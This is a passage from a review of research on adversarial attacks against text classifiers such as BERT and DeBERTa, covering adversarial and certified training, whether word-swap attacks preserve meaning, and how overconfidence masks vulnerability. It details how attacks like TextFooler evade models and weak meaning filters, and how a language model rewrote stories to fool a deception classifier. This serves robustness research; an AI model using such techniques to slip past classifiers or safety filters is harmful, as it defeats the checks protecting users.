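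| PGD, 10 passes | 26.3 | 37.2 | 28.1 |
| FAT, 10 passes | 37.8 | 37.1 | 29.1 |
| FAT, 30 passes | 70.8 | 62.3 | 48.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from training for longer. With the same number of passes, FAT was about as good as PGD on AG News and QNLI. After 30 passes on IMDB, PGD came close to FAT but took about three times as long. Accuracy on unaltered texts levels off after a few passes while robustness keeps improving, so anyone who stops when that accuracy levels off will underestimate this kind of training. The figures for ordinary training and PGD come from an earlier study by other researchers, so the exact gaps are less certain.

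FAT's protection did not depend on where the attacker's words came from. On IMDB, it raised accuracy from 20.3% to 55.1% under BERT-Attack and from 0.4% to 46.8% under GBDA, an attack with full access to the model's parameters. But under MAYA, which also rephrases whole sentences, accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 8.8%.

Yang and colleagues also compared FAT with ASCC on RoBERTa, a later model of the same type as BERT. Under TextFooler on IMDB, FAT scored 74.4% and ASCC 51.9%. FAT's perturbations move a whole text by at most 0.25, so most texts with several swapped words probably lie outside the region FAT searches. If so, these results are further evidence that training can protect a model well beyond the examples it was trained on.

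### Checking every permitted version

A failed attack doesn't prove that a text is safe. The only way to be sure is to check every version. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, did this for short sentences from film reviews. They allowed either up to three synonym swaps, which gave at most 5,136 versions per sentence, or up to three typos on neighbouring keys, which gave at most 1,436,026.

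HotFlip, an attack that uses the gradient to choose its changes, provided both the comparison and the examples for adversarial training. The table shows the percentage of sentences that small networks still classified correctly after HotFlip's attack and the percentage for which they classified every permitted version correctly.

| Training | Synonyms, HotFlip | Synonyms, all versions | Typos, HotFlip | Typos, all versions |
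|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.3 | 69.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| Random changes | 72.7 | 71.6 | 37.8 | 13.7 |
| Adversarial | 76.8 | 74.6 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| Certified | 77.2 | 76.5 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

The full check is the most direct measure of what adversarial training misses. Adversarial training seemed to raise accuracy on typos by 38 points, but the full check shows a gain of only 15.5. In nearly half of the sentences, the HotFlip attack failed to find a harmful version although one existed. For example, the adversarially trained model might appear to handle "you've seen them a million times" safely until someone types "sern" for "seen".

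For synonyms, the gap was only 2.2 points. Each sentence had at most a few thousand versions, so HotFlip found a harmful version of nearly every sentence that had one. Most of the gain from adversarial training was real.

Long texts have too many versions to check, so Jia and colleagues calculate upper and lower limits on the share of texts that the model classifies correctly in every version. An attack gives the upper limit, because any text that it makes the model misclassify is certainly unsafe. A method called interval bound propagation gives the lower limit. For each number in a word's embedding, it finds the smallest and largest values among the permitted words. It then works out, layer by layer, the range of values that each number in the network could take. If the correct class scores highest even in the worst case, the method certifies the text as safe.

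Suppose the score for "positive" is $3a-2b+0.5$, where $a$ lies between 0.2 and 0.5 and $b$ between −0.1 and 0.3. The lowest possible score is $0.6-0.6+0.5=0.5$, so every permitted version is positive.

The ranges are often too wide because the method ignores connections between numbers. If a network subtracts a number between 0 and 1 from itself, the result is always 0, but the method gives a range from −1 to 1. Such errors grow from layer to layer, so a text without a certificate may still be safe. Certified training minimises the upper limit on the loss, which makes the model more robust and the ranges narrower.

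Jia and colleagues trained one network on IMDB with four random rewordings of each review. Its accuracy was 35.2% under a genetic attack, but they could certify only 0.3% of the reviews, so its true accuracy over all permitted versions lies between those figures. Certified training gave 75.0% under attack and 74.2% certified, so the attack could have missed harmful versions of at most 0.8% of the reviews. However, certified training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

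The attack's successes also fit the idea that small effects add up. It often fooled the network trained on random rewordings by changing many words, whereas it fooled the certified network with a couple of swaps or not at all. On SNLI, where the attacker could change only one short sentence, training on random rewordings did nearly as well as certified training, with accuracy under attack of 70.8% compared with 73.7% for one type of network. Random training seems to be adequate only when there are few possible combinations of swaps.

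### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate covers every combination of permitted changes to one text, including combinations that no attack has tried. It does not cover a word outside the list, an added sentence or a paraphrase. In *Weight Perturbation as Defense against Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) call it unrealistic to assume that defenders know the attacker's synonyms. They expect attackers to break such defences with larger lists or with words generated by BERT. A certificate also can't show that the listed words are really synonyms. If "bad" is on the list for "good", the certificate guarantees the same answer for two reviews that deserve different ones. SAFER's certificates also have a small chance of being wrong, because the program estimates the vote from a sample of copies.

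Larger models are harder to certify. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), interval bounds grow exponentially with the number of layers and are too loose to use on BERT. The paper's method instead adds random noise to the model's internal representation of a text, and it certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews. The IMDB figure is lower than the 87.35% that Ye and colleagues reported for SAFER, yet the paper presents its method as an improvement on SAFER. Certified accuracies from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the model and on what the attacker may change.

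*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) also favours methods based on random changes, since they work with any model. RanMASK, which hides random words, needs no list of synonyms, so its certificates allow the attacker to use any replacement words but limit how many words can be replaced. *CluCERT* (2025) gives an example of a single synonym changing a large language model's judgement of sentiment. It argues that hiding words damages grammar and meaning and makes the certificates ineffective against attacks that preserve meaning. Its method filters the input and computes the certificate for the filtered text.

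Certificates for spelling changes remain weak. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) let the attacker insert, delete or replace characters. They train a network so that each edit can change its scores by only a limited amount, then use the winning class's lead to calculate how many edits are guaranteed not to change the answer. Their method is about 10,000 times faster than earlier ones. On AG News, it certified 38.80% of texts against one edit and 13.93% against two.

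## Whether attack texts keep the meaning of the original

Zhang and colleagues' third premise is that attackers' texts mean the same as the originals. If they don't, a classifier that changes its answer may be right, and training on the altered texts with their old labels may do harm. Papers that introduce attacks usually report that the meaning survives, but later checks have produced very different results. For TextFooler alone, estimates of the share of altered texts that pass such checks range from about 4% to 93%.

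### Asking readers

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, tested whether TextFooler and an attack that uses a genetic algorithm keep the meaning of the original. For each attack and dataset, they showed each of 100 successful alterations beside its original to ten crowdworkers. The workers rated their agreement that the changes "preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both below the 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues think an attack should reach. In one text, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

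People's judgments of whether an attack text keeps the original meaning depend on how the question is worded. Earlier studies often asked how similar the two texts were, and people tend to call two texts similar if only a few words differ, even when those words reverse the meaning.

LanguageTool, a grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 38% of the alterations (50% for TextFooler and 32% for the genetic attack). Many were errors that people hardly ever make. For example, "a" appeared before a plural 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered texts, as in "a grates, lanky flick".

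Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, where 1 means identical embeddings. They also required whole sentences to score at least 0.98 for similarity and rejected any text in which LanguageTool found a new error. Average ratings for meaning rose to about 4, but the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB, from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews, and by at least 71 percentage points on each of the five datasets. The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop. Without it, success on IMDB rose to 87.1%, whereas removing the grammar check raised it only to 15.0%.

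Strict limits also reject good replacements, so more than 14% of IMDB reviews may have a valid adversarial version. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) makes this point, and readers in its study accepted some replacements well below the 0.9 limit.

### From single swaps to whole texts

Hauser and colleagues are the harshest critics of word-swap attacks. They showed raters 100 swaps from each of four attacks on BERT, with a few words of context, and asked them to rate on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the change preserved the meaning. They counted a swap as valid if its average rating was above 5, "somewhat agree". By this measure, 24% of TextFooler's swaps were valid, 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's.

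Their best-known figure, that 96% to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning, is a calculation from ratings like these. They call an altered text valid only if every swap in it is valid, and estimate the valid share as

$$\sum_{i} p(i)\,q^{\,i}$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of altered texts with $i$ swaps and $q$ is the share of swaps that are valid. With $q=0.24$, a text with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two swaps 5.8%, and a text with three 1.4%. Averaged over all altered texts, this gives about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE.

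So nobody read the whole texts, and the formula treats the swaps in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this independence assumption makes their estimate too high, because several odd words together probably look worse than each does alone. But the assumption could also make the estimate too low if good swaps were concentrated in certain texts. For example, if 24% of texts had only good swaps and the rest had only bad ones, 24% of the texts would be valid however many swaps they contained.

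Hauser and colleagues also explain how so many poor texts pass TextFooler's own check on sentence similarity. The program compares each new version with the previous one, so a text can drift from the original one word at a time. When they made it compare every version with the original, at the same threshold, TextFooler's success rate on AG News fell from 85.0% to 25.0%.

### What the substituted words are

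*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examines whether replacement words keep the sense of the originals. WordNet groups synonyms by sense. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" could become "commend", but "urge" belongs to a different sense, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home. The PWWS attack uses synonyms from any sense. Of the 26,600 words it replaced in successful attacks on AG News, 20% became synonyms in the right sense and 75% became synonyms in another sense. A program identified the sense of each original word, so some of the mismatches may be its errors.

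Chiang and Lee studied attacks that don't take their candidate replacements from WordNet, and used WordNet to count the synonyms among the first 30 candidates for each word. Counter-fitted embeddings, which TextFooler uses, supplied an average of 0.22 synonyms for the word's meaning in the sentence and 1.01 for its other meanings. BERT's predictions for a hidden word supplied 0.08 and 0.36, respectively. These counts are probably too low because WordNet doesn't list every acceptable replacement, but they suggest that an attack's quality depends mostly on how well it filters its candidates.

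The filters that check whether an attack text keeps the original meaning are weak. The neural network that scores sentence similarity rated texts with antonyms swapped in about as close to the original as texts with synonyms. Even swapping in random common words left the score at roughly 0.8 or more, and many attacks set their minimum score at 0.85 or lower. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* attacked these filters directly by searching for antonym swaps that kept the similarity score high.

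LanguageTool did little better, reporting an average of 0.97 errors per news item when Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs into the wrong form. Chiang and Lee noticed that the stricter version of TextFooler often makes the same kind of change, so its texts are less grammatical than LanguageTool's count of zero new errors suggests. But a wrong verb ending rarely changes a sentence's meaning, so the good ratings for meaning may still be right.

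### Why the estimates differ so much

Two other studies had readers label the altered texts. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) had 378 people judge over 3,000 short reviews, some original and others altered by one of nine attacks. The readers gave the correct label to 71.9% of the altered reviews, compared with 88.8% of the originals. But when they compared altered reviews with the originals and rated whether the meaning was the same, the average was only 2.11 on a scale from 1 (no) to 4 (yes). *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) ran four attacks on 170 IMDB reviews and had about three people rate the sentiment of each altered review.

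The table sets these answers beside the estimates by Hauser and colleagues, in percent.

| What has to survive | TextFooler | PWWS | BERT-Attack | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, for a single swap | 24 | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| Meaning, for every swap in a text (calculated) | 4 | under 4 | under 2 | 1 |
| Correct label, reviews of up to 50 words | 86 | 75 | 71 | 55 |
| Correct label, IMDB reviews | 93 | – | – | 82 |

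Most of the disagreement comes from the question raters were asked. In one review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies". Anyone asked about that swap alone would say it reverses the meaning, but Mozes and colleagues' raters gave the altered review 1.0 on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), presumably because the rest of it made the writer's opinion plain. Text length may matter for the same reason, which could explain why BAE's changes did much less harm in the IMDB study than in the study of short reviews, where readers did little better than guess.

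For a defender, the label matters more than the meaning, since a sentiment classifier should give the right sentiment even for a strangely worded review. By that standard, most of TextFooler's successes are real mistakes by the model. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no significant difference between how often readers mislabelled its texts and how often they mislabelled the originals. PWWS and BERT-Attack did significantly worse. Readers mislabelled roughly a quarter or more of their texts, compared with 11% of the originals. Texts from these attacks mostly don't keep the original meaning, but in sentiment analysis they mostly keep the same correct label.

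Whether an altered text should still get the same output depends on the task. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), on attacks against automated peer review, gives an example in which BERT-Attack changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery". A reviewer might give the altered paper the same score, but a program answering questions about that paper's method should give a different answer.

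### Attacks written by language models

Paraphrases by large language models keep the original meaning much better. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell truthful personal stories from deceptive ones. They then asked people and Llama 3.3, an openly available model, to rewrite stories so that the classifier misclassified them. Each attacker had up to ten attempts and saw the classifier's answer and confidence after each one.

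To check whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, 349 raters judged whether each story followed realistically from a three-sentence summary of the original. They rated Llama's versions as highly as the originals, so Pfründer and colleagues kept all of them. They rated people's versions lower, and the researchers discarded the 70 lowest-rated of 293. Among the rewrites that remained, Llama made 90.6% of deceptive stories pass as truthful, compared with 52.7% for people. Llama made only 4.2% of truthful stories pass as deceptive, compared with 52.2% for people.

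The check is loose, because a summary such as "We moved and got a new dog" lets a rewrite invent or drop many details. Still, it is good evidence that a language model can fool a classifier without producing the garbled sentences typical of word swaps.

Researchers now also use language models to judge whether attack texts keep the meaning of the original. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, used one to compare their word-swap attack with earlier ones and reported that theirs preserves meaning better. Such a ranking doesn't measure how many of the texts keep their meaning.

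### Whether a clumsy text can still do harm

An attacker needs the model to give a wrong answer and may not care whether the text is well written. Morris and colleagues give the example of pirated documents, whose readers don't mind alterations as long as the meaning stays the same. Most of the grammatical errors wouldn't matter for such attacks.

Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that an attack text meant to persuade must still convince human readers. They cite a fake news story altered to mention "Donald Hobo", which might get past a detector but would convince nobody. In their study, readers thought a computer had altered 60.3% of the attacked reviews and 21.4% of the originals.

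Both views seem right about their own cases, but neither justifies counting an attack as successful if the text has lost its content. A detector does no harm by letting through an insult that no longer insults anyone. Altered texts can also be less clear. On a scale from 1 to 4, readers rated the clarity of altered reviews at 2.60 and of originals at 3.44. Reviews altered by PWWS scored lowest, at 2.26. When other researchers tested attacks on tweets, crude typos conveyed abuse almost perfectly, while BERT-Attack's substitutions conveyed very little. So the reply defends obvious attacks well, but it is less convincing as a defence of using the standard word-swap attacks to represent them.

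### Fickle and obstinate models

Adversarial training could also make a model ignore differences that matter. Accuracy on unaltered text is a poor measure of whether this has happened. When Morris and colleagues added 7,382 of TextFooler's texts to a training set of 9,595 sentences from film reviews, accuracy on unaltered test sentences fell only slightly. Adding 825 texts from the stricter attack raised it slightly. Averaged over five training runs, neither addition significantly changed the model's robustness to the attacks.

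Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, measured the problem more directly. They call a model fickle if it changes its answer when the correct answer hasn't changed, and obstinate if it keeps its answer when the correct answer has changed. Let $f(x)$ be the model's answer to a text $x$, $O(x)$ the correct answer, and $\tilde{x}$ the altered text. The two errors are then

$$\text{fickle: } f(\tilde{x})\ne f(x),\; O(\tilde{x})=O(x)\qquad \text{obstinate: } f(\tilde{x})=f(x),\; O(\tilde{x})\ne O(x)$$

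Nearly all research on text attacks deals with fickleness.

One of their examples comes from MNLI, a dataset in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another. The first sentence is "But employers are still driving, and that's all that counts." The second is "Employers have continued to operate motor vehicles, and that's all that matters." BERT correctly answered that the first implies the second, with 99.3% confidence. When a synonym attack changed "employers" to "employer" in the first sentence and "continued" to "incessant" in the second, BERT switched to "neutral", which is fickle. When an antonym attack instead changed "Employers" to "employee" in the second sentence, BERT still answered that the first implied it, with 99.5% confidence. That is obstinate, because the sentences are now about different people. (The synonym version is also poor English, which rather supports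 the critics of such attacks.)

Chen, Ji and Evans tested how training affects both errors by attacking BERT models with synonyms from GloVe embeddings and antonyms from WordNet. They used MNLI and QQP, a set of question pairs from Quora that the model labels as duplicates or non-duplicates. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Training | MNLI, synonyms | MNLI, antonyms | QQP, synonyms | QQP, antonyms |
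|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6 | 57.5 | 21.2 | 44.9 |
| A2T | 21.7 | 56.5 | 14.7 | 36.3 |
| SAFER | 10.6 | 63.3 | 4.8 | 50.1 |
| Balanced | 25.7 | 34.3 | 15.7 | 16.2 |

SAFER's random synonyms greatly reduced fickleness (changing a prediction when the meaning stays the same) but made BERT more obstinate (likely to keep a prediction when the meaning changes) on both datasets. Obstinacy increased more with RoBERTa on MNLI, where the success rate of antonym attacks rose from 55.9% to 67.2%. BERT's accuracy on unaltered MNLI pairs hardly changed (83.8% against 84.0%), so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed its greater obstinacy.

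A2T, which searches for harmful synonyms, didn't increase obstinacy with BERT, and on QQP it reduced it. The difference may come from where the two methods get their substitute words. SAFER used neighbours in ordinary GloVe embeddings, which often place antonyms close together, so it may have trained the model to treat some opposites as equivalent. A2T normally uses embeddings that keep antonyms apart. Chen, Ji and Evans didn't test this explanation. When they added or removed negations, SAFER increased obstinacy on QQP but had no clear effect on MNLI.

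They blame a mismatch between distance and meaning. If the version with an antonym lies closer to the original than the version with a synonym, any ball around the original that includes the synonym version also includes the antonym version. Training would then push the model to give the same answer for both. This is a serious worry about enlarging the radius in benign training, but the experiment didn't include embedding perturbations, so it can't show how large the effect would be.

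Balanced Adversarial Training adds a penalty for getting these distances the wrong way round. In the version shown in the table, it is

$$\max\big(0,\; d(x,\tilde{x}_f)+m-d(x,\tilde{x}_o)\big)$$

where $d$ is the distance between the model's representations of two texts, $\tilde{x}_f$ is a version with synonyms, $\tilde{x}_o$ a version with an antonym, and $m$ a margin, usually 1. If the synonym version is 0.2 away and the antonym version 0.3, the penalty is 0.9. Moving the antonym version out to 0.9 cuts it to 0.3. This gave much the lowest obstinacy, but synonym attacks succeeded more than twice as often as they did against SAFER.

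Some cases counted as obstinacy aren't errors, because replacing a word with its antonym doesn't always change the correct answer. "The weather is great and we should go out and have fun" implies that we should do something outdoors, and it still does if "great" becomes "bad". Training a model to react to every antonym could therefore make it fickle in a new way, by teaching it to change its answer when the correct answer stays the same. Chen, Ji and Evans reduced this problem by attacking only sentence pairs whose correct label an antonym was likely to change.

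### On and off the manifold

Odd texts and ordinary rewordings may call for different defences. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) draws the corresponding distinction for images. Natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, which the paper pictures as a surface, the data manifold. (A semantic manifold is narrower, since it contains only texts that mean the same as a given text.) An altered image counts as an on-manifold adversarial example only if it is still a natural image and its original class is still the most probable one, so a handwritten 5 altered until it looks like a 6 doesn't count.

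Stutz and colleagues looked for attacks that stay on the manifold, the set of realistic images. They used a program that generates images from a short list of numbers, and changed those numbers instead of the pixels. For one dataset, they made the images themselves by shifting, stretching and rotating letters from 1,000 fonts, so they knew the manifold exactly. Ordinary pixel attacks moved images off the manifold in a direction almost perpendicular to it. As the researchers added training images, attacks on the manifold succeeded less often and the model's ordinary error rate fell with them, but pixel attacks succeeded about as often as before.

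They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary errors that more data would correct. Training on these examples improved accuracy, whereas a model trained against pixel attacks needed up to twice as much data to match the accuracy of ordinary training.

Training that shifts the embeddings of benign text resembles training against pixel attacks, because the shifted embeddings don't correspond to any actual text. But the comparison is imperfect, because Miyato and colleagues improved accuracy on film reviews by training with shifted embeddings.

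Zhang and colleagues blame a shortage of training data for the model's mistakes. That explanation fits attacks that use ordinary sentences with the same meaning, but many word-swap texts are odd. Hauser and colleagues found that the words TextFooler replaced in AG News appeared a median of 736 times in the training data, while their replacements appeared a median of 18 times. For PWWS, the medians were 889 and 24. Adding more news items to the training data would therefore provide few examples of such words in such places. Training on deliberately odd texts can help, though. When Hauser and colleagues replaced important words with random neighbours during training, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG News and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp, with almost no change in accuracy on unaltered texts.

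BERT-Attack's replacements were much more common, with a median of 344 appearances, so its texts may lie closer to the data manifold. But only 7% of the swaps kept the meaning, so the texts often leave the original's semantic manifold. Llama's rewritten stories come closest to what Zhang and colleagues assume, because they are fluent and keep at least the gist of the original. The classifier that Llama fooled had trained on about 4,500 stories. More stories or more paraphrases might well have made it harder to fool, but Pfründer and colleagues didn't retrain it to find out.

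## Whether surviving a test attack shows a larger decision region

Most of the evidence for adversarial training so far comes from attacks that failed. An attack can fail because training has enlarged the model's decision region to include the rewordings the attack tried, or because the attack missed harmful rewordings that are still outside the region. When Huang and colleagues checked every permitted typo against an adversarially trained network, they found harmful typos that the attack had missed for nearly half the sentences.

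Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, found that an attack can also fail because the model's confidence scores are too high. They call this an "illusion of robustness", since texts that make the model answer wrongly still exist.

### How extreme confidence hides the boundary

A word-substitution attack chooses swaps by how much they lower the model's probability for the correct class. If the model gives one class a probability close to 100% for nearly every text, swaps barely change that probability, and the attack has no useful basis for choosing among them.

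A number called the temperature, $T$, controls how sharply the softmax function separates the classes:

$$P(c\mid x;T)=\frac{\exp(l_c/T)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i/T)}$$

Here $l_c$ is the model's score for class $c$, and the sum runs over all classes. Ordinary softmax has $T=1$. A lower temperature pushes the probabilities towards 0% and 100%, and a higher one brings them closer together. Dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change which score is highest, so the model picks the same class at any temperature.

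Suppose a classifier gives a positive film review a score of 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative". One swap lowers the first score to 1.8, and a longer series of swaps lowers it to −0.2. The probability of "positive" is then:

| Text | Scores | $T=1$ | $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 and 0 | 88.1% | 99.9999998% |
| One swap | 1.8 and 0 | 85.8% | 99.9999985% |
| Several swaps | −0.2 and 0 | 45.0% | 11.9% |

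At the ordinary temperature, the single swap lowers the probability by 2.3 percentage points, so the program can detect that the swap helps. At the low temperature, the same swap lowers it by about a millionth of a point. The model still misclassifies the last text at both temperatures, because the decision boundary lies where the two scores are equal and changing the temperature doesn't move it.

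The same fact applies to chatbot filters. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) points out that changing the temperature can't affect whether a filter gives the same answer to a text and its paraphrase, as long as the threshold stays at 50%. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a detector of malicious instructions wrongly flagged 38.25% of a set of difficult harmless texts both before and after a temperature change.

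With only two classes, an exact calculation would rank the swaps in the same order at any temperature. But computers usually store probabilities to about seven digits, and at that precision the first two texts in the table both get exactly 100%. Raina and colleagues compared how attacks ranked each text's words by influence on an ordinary model and on a copy with a very low temperature. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.28 for PWWS and 0.29 for TextFooler, where 1 would mean the same order. The two models compute identical scores, so rounding probably explains most of the difference.

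### Gains that disappear after recalibration

Raina and colleagues ran their main experiment on DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, using Rotten Tomatoes, the dataset of film-review sentences that other studies call MR. They first changed only the temperature of an undefended model, which raised its average confidence from 97.1% to 99.98%. Its accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 17.8% to 54.4%, even though changing the temperature did not change the label it gives to any text.

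Overconfidence can also arise by accident. Some training programs use gradient normalisation, which rescales the gradient to the same length at every update, whereas the usual practice is to shorten only very long gradients. Gradients normally shrink as a model becomes more confident, so restoring their length probably keeps raising its confidence. When Raina and colleagues removed gradient normalisation from one adversarial training method, average confidence fell from 99.97% to 96.98%.

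To avoid being misled by apparent robustness, an evaluator can recalibrate the model before attacking it. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The evaluator chooses the temperature that gives the lowest average loss on labelled texts kept out of training, runs the attack on a copy of the model rescaled by that temperature, and then submits the resulting texts to the original model. The original misclassifies any text that the copy misclassifies, because the two always pick the same class.

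The table gives accuracy under attack, in percent, before and after recalibration.

| Model | TextFooler, before | TextFooler, after | PWWS, before | PWWS, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 17.8 | 17.8 | 20.4 | 20.5 |
| Undefended, low temperature | 54.4 | 17.8 | 59.3 | 20.5 |
| Ordinary training, normalised gradients | 47.2 | 18.8 | 53.0 | 21.4 |
| PGD, normalised gradients | 58.0 | 17.7 | 64.5 | 25.2 |
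| ASCC, normalised gradients | 54.3 | 15.1 | 64.0 | 23.5 |

PGD training seemed to triple accuracy under TextFooler, but none of that gain remained. ASCC, which trains on mixtures of synonyms, ended up slightly less accurate than the undefended model. Both methods kept a gain of a few points under PWWS.

The ASCC row may repeat another result instead of reporting a new measurement. After recalibration, its figures for all four attacks in the study match those for ASCC trained without gradient normalisation to two decimal places, and so do the spreads between training runs. Two separately trained sets of models are unlikely to agree this closely. The PGD figures don't have this problem.

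The size of the illusion varies with the attack and the dataset. Lowering the undefended model's temperature raised its accuracy by 37 points under TextFooler but only 6 under BAE. Under TextFooler, accuracy rose from 31.6% to 84.8% on AG News, and from 5.8% to 16.6% on a set of tweets labelled by emotion.

Disrupting an attacker's search may protect a model, but only against people who search by following its probabilities. Raina and colleagues assume that the evaluator can read the model's scores. An attacker who sees only rounded probabilities can't recalibrate in the same way, and may find an overconfident model harder to fool. However, the crude typos that Chen and colleagues tested on abusive tweets needed only the model's decisions. The model also makes all the same mistakes as before, so anyone who finds a harmful rewording another way can use it.

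### What remains of the ordinary methods

Adversarial training without gradient normalisation gave smaller gains, but recalibration left them almost unchanged. PGD scored 19.9% under TextFooler and 26.7% under PWWS, and FreeLB scored 19.5% and 24.6%. Both beat the undefended model by 2 points under TextFooler and by 4 to 6 points under PWWS. This training therefore seems to enlarge the decision region somewhat, at least in the directions that PWWS explores.

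These gains are small even though the training radius wasn't tight (five steps of 0.03, with a limit of 1). On AG News, the same settings raised PGD's accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 45.9%. Raina and colleagues report that figure without recalibration. The Rotten Tomatoes results suggest that most of the gain is real, but they can't confirm it for a different dataset.

Training on altered texts protected best against the attack that produced them. A model trained on misspellings from the DeepWordBug attack was 37.4% accurate under that attack, compared with 20.1% for the undefended model. The trained model was only 22.4% accurate under TextFooler.

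### Training at a high temperature

Raina and colleagues also tried to use the effect of temperature to provide real protection. During training, they divide the model's scores by a large number, 200 in the main experiment, before calculating the loss. The gap between the two scores must then be 400 instead of 2 to give the correct class a probability of 88%. They remove the division after training.

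A model trained in this way scored 56.6% under TextFooler. Recalibration reduced this to 26.8%, compared with 18.8% for a model trained at the ordinary temperature and tested in the same way. Only about 8 points of the apparent gain were therefore real. Accuracy under PWWS rose from 21.4% to 31.5%, and accuracy on unaltered sentences fell by a point. The method also helped when combined with others, raising PGD's recalibrated accuracy under TextFooler from 17.7% to 24.6%.

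It is unclear why this helps. Raina and colleagues suggest that larger gaps between scores force an attacker to make a greater change. But multiplying all the scores by 200 would widen the gaps without moving the boundary. Larger gaps can help only if they grow faster than the effect of a swap on the scores, and Raina and colleagues don't measure whether they do. They leave a rigorous explanation to later work.

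The gains also depend on the dataset. The next table shows recalibrated accuracy under TextFooler for ordinary training and for the best higher temperature that Raina and colleagues tried. In CoLA, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and in MRPC, whether two sentences mean the same thing.

| Dataset | $T=1$ | Best higher temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 18.8 | 26.8 ($T=200$) |
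| Tweets by emotion | 6.5 | 11.8 ($T=200$) |
| CoLA | 5.4 | 9.2 ($T=10$) |
| QNLI | 20.7 | 23.5 ($T=50$) |
| MRPC | 38.8 | 43.9 ($T=10$) |
| AG News | 29.5 | 29.1 ($T=1.5$) |
| AG News, 10,000 training texts | 32.3 | 38.3 ($T=10$) |

Picking the best of several temperatures overstates the method's benefit, and some of the differences are no larger than the spread between training runs. On the tweets, the gain came with a drop in ordinary accuracy from 92.7% to 85.7%. On the full AG News dataset, a temperature of 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler to 23.5%. Training on about a tenth of the data restored the benefit, and Raina and colleagues don't know why.

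*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* reports that training at a temperature of 10 raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 9.9% to 47.8% on the same film-review sentences. The benchmark used the default attacks and describes no recalibration. With recalibration, Raina and colleagues measured only 23.2% at that temperature. The two studies may differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that much of the benchmark's gain came from disrupting the attack's search.

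*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* attributes the gain to softer, better calibrated predictions. The division softens predictions during training, but the model also learns to produce large gaps, which make it overconfident once the division is removed.

*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) reports "enormous robustness" to gradient-based attacks in image classifiers trained at high temperatures. The classifiers' extreme confidence makes their gradients tiny, which can make these attacks fail. Measuring how much of the robustness is real would require an attack on recalibrated scores.

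### What a sound test requires

A successful attack proves that a text lies outside the region the model classifies correctly, provided the text has kept its correct label, but a failed attack may only mean that the search wasn't good enough. Low accuracies under attack are therefore easier to trust than high ones. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* reports that PGD and FreeLB slightly lowered DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler on film-review sentences, to 5.4% and 8.6% respectively. Overconfidence could only have raised these figures.

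Raina and colleagues recommend recalibrating the model in every test of robustness, but recalibration can fail, so the evaluator also needs to check that it worked. When they gave the undefended model a very high temperature, so that its average confidence was barely above 50%, its accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 20.1% to 32.2%. Recalibration left the confidence at practically 50% and the accuracy at 31.5%. They then searched directly for the temperature at which the attack did the most damage, and accuracy fell to 22.0%. This search takes much longer because each temperature requires a new round of attacks.

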